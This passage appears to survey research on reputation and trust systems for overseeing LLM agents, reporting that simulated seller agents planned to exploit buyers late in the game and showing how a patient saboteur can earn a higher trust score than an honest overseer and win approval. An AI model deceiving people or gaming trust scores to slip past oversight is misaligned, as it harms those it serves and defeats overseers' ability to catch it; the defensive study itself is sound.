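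Language models can plan this kind of betrayal without being told to. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated online markets where a seller's reputation was the only safeguard. When the researchers probed the sellers' intentions, every seller planned to take advantage of buyers near the end, when its reputation would no longer matter.

*DynaTrust* (2026) guards against agents that behave well at first and then turn malicious. It lets trust grow slowly and cuts it sharply after a confirmed unsafe act. This limits a saboteur to one or two successes, but the first may be enough to achieve its goal. Harsh penalties also hurt honest overseers if an auditor can't tell a missed flaw from a lie. If one error counts as much as ten correct judgments, an overseer who is right 80% of the time gets a trust score of about 0.29, while a patient saboteur who is right 95% of the time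 gets 0.66.

*MiniRep* (2026) limits the influence of groups of agents that run on the same model, and lets current evidence reduce an agent's influence in a debate even if the agent has a strong reputation. A test that demonstrates the login flaw would count against the saboteur whatever its record. If no honest overseer has found the flaw, there is no such evidence, and the saboteur's good record will count in favour of approval.
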